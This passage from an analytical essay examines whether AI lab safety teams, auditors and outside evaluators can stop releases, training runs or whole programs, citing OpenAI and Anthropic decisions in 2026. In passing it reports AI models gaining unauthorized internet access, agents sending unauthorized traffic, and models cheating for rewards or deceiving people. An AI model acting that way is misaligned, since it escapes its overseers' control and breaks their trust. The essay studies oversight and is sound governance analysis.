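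In an earlier case, in April 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Safety researchers have more reason than most employees to talk to outsiders, so even a rule that OpenAI applied evenly would catch more of them, and the apparent pattern may not mean that the company singled them out. The most useful comparison would be with employees who shared similar material but had never criticized the company. If they kept their jobs, OpenAI's explanation would be hard to believe.

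The remaining staff know that three colleagues who dealt with outside evaluators have gone, but they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. A cautious employee will therefore say less to evaluators than the rules allow, even if OpenAI was justified.

On October 8 the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which makes recommendations to the board. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. Granting these requests would provide better information about danger but would not stop a model or a training run.

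### Anthropic's six-week delay

The employees who spoke to Mills in November wanted labs to stop training new models. Neither company has done so, but on November 30 Amodei announced a delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy it.

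Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and Business Standard describes it as proactive. That distinguishes it from OpenAI's two pauses, but an incident at another company did contribute indirectly, since the break-in at Hugging Face had helped convince Amodei in September that AI should slow down.

The public evidence doesn't establish whether Anthropic's safety staff persuaded Amodei. Mills's article of November 24 can't have caused the delays to pretraining, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned them in it, but the worries behind the article could have. In September Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", but he was quoting Amodei's essay, so by then the two men agreed in public. It is not known whether he or anyone on his team had argued for that view privately beforehand. Until somebody who was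 there describes the discussion, the credit belongs to Amodei and the company.

A six-week delay is a real sacrifice by the industry's standards. Amodei pointed out that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. That is more than the February policy seemed to commit Anthropic to.

It is a small slowdown compared with how fast the company is moving. METR, which Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, a year at the new speed would bring

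2 × (52 − 6) = 92 weeks

of progress at the old one. It didn't stop all work. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale internal research continues.

What the delay achieves will depend on what people do in those weeks. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It is also revising its training data and reinforcement learning environments. These changes could outlast the delay, and they take people away from making models more capable. The promise to wait longer resembles the conditions Lafarge set for its filler plant. The promise will matter if Anthropic has decided in advance what progress it needs to see, and if somebody will refuse to start the run without it.

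Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for security and safety research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. The aim is to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

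The rule slows research by less than 14 days, because researchers can still use the previous model. Say that the new model would let them work twice as fast, and that the next advance would take 100 days at that speed. During the wait they do 7 days' worth of the work, and the remaining 93 days' worth takes 93 days:

14 + 93 = 107 days.

The rule then delays the next advance by a week. It may still be worth having because of what researchers discover during the two weeks, but only if a bad discovery can extend the wait.

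Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently didn't panic about the delay, but the rise doesn't prove they liked it. Amodei's essay also said Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own where it could, and Mynavi News reports that this passage drew attention as shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell.

Anthropic may also have put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post scornful of the essay. Grande (2026) reports more vaguely that the leaders of both labs pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models. The post's claim is plausible but needs a better source.

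### The decisions compared

The table lists disputes over leaders, staff and general policy under "Program", because they concerned a lab's work as a whole.

| At stake | Episode | Source of the concern | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers and alignment tests | OpenAI | OpenAI canceled the release and launched GPT-6.1 Sol the next day |
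| Training run | OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Probably the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Two weeks without some reinforcement learning |
| Training run | OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | A model's unauthorized internet access | OpenAI | A pause in training and evaluating most of its capable models |
| Training run | Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Amodei, as a precaution; the staff's part is unknown | Anthropic | Pretraining moved to January or later |
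| Training run | Anthropic's 14-day wait, November 2026 | Amodei, as a precaution | Anthropic | A trial, with safety research exempt |
| Program | Altman's dismissal, November 2023 | Sutskever and other board members | The board | Altman returned after five days |
| Program | Superalignment, May 2024 | Leike | OpenAI | Leike left and OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Program | Anthropic's pledge to pause, February 2026 | Competition; the staff's part is unknown | Anthropic | Anthropic dropped the pledge |
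| Program | OpenAI's safety reorganization, July 2026 | Faster training and releases, according to Chen | OpenAI | Heidecke left and his teams moved under Glaese |
| Program | Resignations, September and October 2026 | Coxon and Robinson | Each for himself | More employees spoke out; both labs kept building |
| Program | Dismissals at OpenAI, by October 2026 | Three researchers worried about monitoring; OpenAI cites mishandled information | OpenAI | The three appealed to the Safety and Security Committee |
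| Program | Calls to stop training new models, November 2026 | Unnamed insiders | Neither lab has agreed to stop | Both labs continue |

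## Whether a safety team can argue for ending a project

Safety staff probably helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but there is no public case of a safety team ending a lab's whole program. The five conditions that separated the French exit champions from the early critics help explain why. A team can meet a condition when it argues against one model but fail the same condition when it argues against building such models at all.

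### Inside knowledge

Safety staff know more about a model's faults than almost anyone else because they run the tests, read the records of what agents have done, and work with models the public has never used. That knowledge should be enough for a decision about a release.

They may not understand a fault soon enough, though. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. They want each lab to publish two figures for every new generation of models: how long the lab took to build it, and how long an independent team took to finish a review it had defined beforehand.

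In an invented example, a lab finishes a new model every four months, and its only review team needs five months for each one. The team can't start on the next model until it has finished the last:

first model: ready in month 4, review finished in month 9;

fourth model: ready in month 16, review finished in month 24.

In month 24 the lab also finishes its sixth model, so the reviewers are reporting on a system two generations old. A second team would clear the backlog, so Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the two figures as a warning rather than a limit. They ask each lab to say in advance what reviewers must complete before the next step begins.

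Whether to end a whole program also depends on what rivals would do and whether governments would restrain them. Someone who tests models has no special knowledge of either. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a separate division to track adversaries' progress and plan what to do if the risks are found to be unacceptable. But the project it describes is hypothetical and would be run by the US government, which has intelligence agencies. A company's safety team would have to argue from much poorer information.

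### Credibility, and the conflict in the job

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly repeated some of their safety researchers' warnings, so they evidently find those researchers credible on technical matters. The difficulty is that the staff who look for dangers often also develop the safeguards that make a release acceptable.

In the earlier illustration, a release was worthwhile for everyone together if the risk of disaster was below 0.1%. Suppose a model carries a risk of 0.3% without safeguards and 0.05% with them. The safety team has turned a doomed release into a worthwhile one, which is a good reason to have the team. But if the team overrates its safeguards and the true risk with them is 0.2%, the release is still doomed, and executives who might have hesitated can cite the team's approval as evidence that it is sound.

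Successful repairs can also prolong a program. At Essilor, the fix for the separating layers became the argument for a third launch. Each fault a safety team repairs is likewise a reason to train the next model, even if the faults are getting harder to repair. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the team may be too busy with the current model to ask whether its repairs are keeping up with the faults.

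A safety team that could have approved a release is believable when it refuses, for the same reason that an objection from a colleague who objects selectively is more informative than one from a habitual skeptic. The team also knows which repairs it has already tried.

That defense works much better for a release than for a program. Nobody asks a safety team to approve the program every few months, so the team has no record of saying yes to it. Its first objection would look like a change of heart or an attack on the company's purpose, and leaders would have no earlier judgments to compare it with.

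A lab could reduce the conflict by separating the people who build safeguards from the people who judge them. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, which has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check any software that could endanger astronauts. But people who have never built a safeguard may not know where it is likely to fail. The second team also wouldn't assess the program as a whole unless somebody asked it to.

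### Evidence judged by agreed criteria

Unlike Essilor's early critic, safety teams have written thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests to check models against them. But people can still disagree about what the results show. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The evidence included a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought had little bearing on the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

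A numerical threshold doesn't settle such disputes. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of an August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

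Brinsa is a commentator summarizing METR's findings, but his account illustrates a general problem. A lab at 1.97 is in practically the same situation as a lab at 2, but a rule that took effect at 2 would apply only to the second, and the company subject to the rule makes the estimate. An outsider could make the estimate instead. The rule could also apply as soon as the top of the plausible range passes 2, so that a company couldn't avoid it by reporting a central estimate just below 2.

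### What the labs' frameworks decide

Each of the three leading labs has published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company set out to revise this framework after its Astra model came close to the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes safety reviews at each stage from research to release. Their determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them. The word "may" leaves open whether the group considers any particular decision.

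Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and told the board before going ahead. That officer was the closest the three labs had to a safety official who makes decisions instead of advising. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, internal governance bodies judge whether the case for a model's safety is good enough for release.

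So safety staff mostly supply the analysis, and somebody else has the stop authority, the recognized power to halt a release, a training run or a program. The frameworks also apply to individual models rather than the whole program. When a model crosses a threshold, the lab has to add safeguards or wait until it can, and then it may continue. None of the three frameworks, in their 2025 versions, named a result that would end the program. Amodei did promise that Anthropic would stop its program if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he attached no test to that promise.

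A lab could derive such a test from decisions it already makes. In an invented example, a safety team catches nine out of ten dangerous models and never rejects a safe one. While one new model in twenty is dangerous, the team rejects 4.5% of them. If a change in training makes half of the new models dangerous, it rejects 45%. The lab adopts a rule that three rejections among any ten models halt the program. For a given ten models, the chance of a halt is

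one in twenty dangerous: about 1%;

half dangerous: about 90%.

Without the rule, the lab would treat the same three rejections as three separate delays. But a team that knows its next rejection will halt everything may find a reason to pass the model, so outsiders would need to run the tests, or at least repeat some of them.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a broader measure of whether the safety problem is getting harder. Her project would track how often models cheat for rewards, deceive people or yield to users trying to get around their safeguards, and whether the remedies keep working as models grow. Its leaders would keep the option of giving up on rapid progress if the evidence went against them.

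Hastings-Woodhouse would also reverse the burden of proof. Before a training run and each later stage, technical staff would have to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Critics at Essilor and Lafarge had to show that a project was failing, but under this rule a program could stop without such proof. She concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. A company that adopted her rule honestly would be agreeing to stop for an unknown length of time, which may make this the hardest part of her proposal for a company to accept.

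### Backing from people with authority

The board is a safety team's natural exit sponsor, but it usually hears about a model from the executives who want to release it. An internal audit function would give it another source. Jonas Schuett was among the first to argue for one at AI labs, in 2024, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it might work. A chief audit executive would propose what to examine in the coming months, the board would approve the plan, and the auditors would report their findings to it.

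The auditors could examine a model's behavior, the systems around it, such as access controls and monitoring, or the company's governance, including who can open a release gate and who can override one. Gomez and colleagues think that audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they go out of date fastest and need the scarcest experts. Governance changes more slowly, and ordinary auditors already know how to examine it. Frequency matters too. Developers were bringing out major models about every 110 days, according to an estimate from 2024 that the paper cites, so an annual audit would cover

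365/110 ≈ 3.3

releases at once, most of them months after anyone could have stopped them.

An internal auditor at Lafarge could have told the board that managers had released the money for the filler plant without meeting the conditions. That might have been enough to stop construction. But auditors mainly check whether people follow the company's rules. If a lab's rules contain no test for its program, an auditor could find that everyone followed them even though the program is doomed.

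The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, requires them to assign responsibility for assuring the board that they handle severe risks adequately. It doesn't require an internal audit department. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at the labs covered company-wide governance. Schuett had warned that auditors would struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

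Outside auditors are less exposed to that pressure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out audits at either of the top two levels.

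Two details of this proposal would help an exit champion. The board would get the full report even if the public got a redacted one, so its members could not later say they had lacked the evidence. Findings would also lapse automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, so a lab could not keep citing a favorable audit of a model it had since changed. The auditors could verify, criticize and recommend, but the company would still make the decisions. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models and might gain work from the plan.

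Anthropic has given outside evaluators more access than most labs have. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early evaluations for the labs as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements and commitments on access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly.

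In the first assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a serious reason for anyone worried about a race, but the redactions still leave readers unable to check most of the reasoning. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

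Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such evaluators lack three things that make bank supervision work: money that doesn't come from the institution they supervise, a series of increasingly serious responses, and the power to carry out the most serious one. METR already has much of the first. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no compensation for this work, though labs supply access and the use of their models, and METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) agrees that evaluators should not hold Anthropic shares. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them, so they can choose lenient evaluators.

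The other two things are missing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying a supervisory team inside each lab from a fund that all the labs contribute to. A concern would go first to a named senior person, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the top, somebody who doesn't report to the chief executive could stop the lab from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. As far as they could see, no lab had said who outside the company could stop anything.

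A supervisor with this power could halt a program by repeatedly refusing new training runs, but it might never use the power. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and worried about the bank for years, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite this case as a weakness in their own proposal, and therefore want a record of a supervisor's decisions not to act. They disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in labs keeping such records.

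A company can more easily introduce a tool for stopping AI work than give an outsider the right to use it. The news list on OpenAI's *Safety* page includes Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads that the company announced on November 9. Rosenbacke and colleagues would still ask who may use it and whether that person would keep their job afterward.

### Willingness to bear the cost

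Several safety researchers have resigned over their concerns, and three say they lost their jobs because of theirs, so there is no general shortage of courage. But a researcher who leaves can no longer see the test results, and Royer's exit champions succeeded by staying.

Ending a program would also end much of the safety team's work, whereas the French exit champions had other duties. Researchers who hold back one model still have the next one to test, but if they recommend ending the program, they could lose their jobs and perhaps some of the value of their shares in the company. A lab could reduce this conflict of interest by promising its safety staff several years' pay if the program ends.

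Hastings-Woodhouse recommends addressing the fear of punishment with a channel modeled on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process. An employee who thinks a technical decision is unsafe takes the case to a panel of three people, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command. A surrogate can present the case to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee can appeal the panel's decision. She distinguishes this from channels that only pass dissent to leaders, who have little obligation to respond. Lafarge's critic might have done much better before such a panel, which would have had to discuss the bad test instead of the critic's inexperience.

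Anonymity would be hard to preserve in a small safety team, where colleagues already know who worries about what. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that fear of retaliation has deterred people from using existing channels, and that some have faced retaliation even though most agencies forbid it. The process also suits technical questions, such as whether a test was adequate. Three engineers could reasonably order a repeat of the test, but they have no obvious right to tell a company to leave the business.

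She would also allow anyone on the technical staff to halt a training run immediately by telling a single designated contact. The longer the halt, the more senior the person who would have to approve it, and the board would have the last word. The obvious worry is a flood of false alarms. Suppose that there are 2,000 technical staff, that each of them mistakenly halts a run once in twenty years, and that it takes two hours to restart. The lost time is

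(2,000/20) × 2 = 200 hours a year,

or about 2% of the year. This seems affordable if even one of the halts might prevent a disaster. A saboteur could use the same power, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request a pause, with a quick review. That is safer against sabotage but may be too slow in an emergency.

| Reform | What it could stop | Who could overrule it | Adopted? |
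|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases before the board | Any stage of a project, including training | Nobody below the board | Proposed for a government project |
| Internal audit | Nothing directly | Executives and the board, by ignoring the findings | Little sign of it at the labs by the end of 2025 |
| Third-party audit | Nothing directly | The company | In part, at the lowest level |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | The company, which can also redact their evidence | At Anthropic since October 2026; OpenAI has promised it |
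| Supervisor with stop authority | Large training runs, releases, agents outside a sandbox | An independent body | No |
| Formal dissent channel | A contested technical decision, if the panel agrees | Whoever hears the appeal | At the US nuclear regulator; proposed for AI |
| Pause by technical staff | A training run, briefly | Senior staff and the board | Proposed for a government project |

### If rivals carry on

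Executives can answer a safety team at any of these levels by saying that rivals will keep racing if the lab stops. This objection has little force against withholding a release, because the lab keeps the model and can still study it and train a better one. Withholding prevents less harm if a rival already sells something equally dangerous, but the safety team can point this out and the decision makers can weigh it.

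The objection that rivals won't stop has some force against ending a training run or giving up a method, but the size of the loss varies. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, which the company accepted without waiting for its rivals. A safety team that wants to abandon a training method can ask how many weeks the company would lose and what danger this would remove. Saying that rivals won't stop doesn't answer that question unless somebody estimates what effect the lost weeks would have.

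The objection applies most strongly to ending the whole program. In the earlier illustration, the careful lab's exit raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 12%, while a general slowdown cut it to 3%.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a partial answer, in which the contract's binding stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of labs have signed. If all labs have to sign before the stops take effect, a lab that signs will face a risk of 10% or 3%, but never the 12% that follows from leaving alone. The safety team can then argue for signing instead of quitting, a much easier case to make to an executive who believes in staying.

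The last lab left to sign can keep the others racing by refusing, and if the contract takes effect without it, it may have the market to itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers should refuse to deal with labs that stay outside, but they admit that this would bind only those willing to take part. They think a law will eventually be necessary. A national law would not bind foreign labs, so Hastings-Woodhouse also wants research into ways of verifying an international agreement, including controls built into AI chips.

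None of this is a reason to avoid finding out whether the program is doomed. An internal audit doesn't slow a training run much, and publishing who can stop a run reveals no technical secrets. A safety team can't check whether its lab is more careful than its rivals, because it doesn't see the rivals' test results. An evaluator with equal access to several labs could compare how often their models misbehave under the same conditions. If the supposedly more careful lab did no better than the others, its safety team would have the evidence it now lacks for arguing that the lab should leave.
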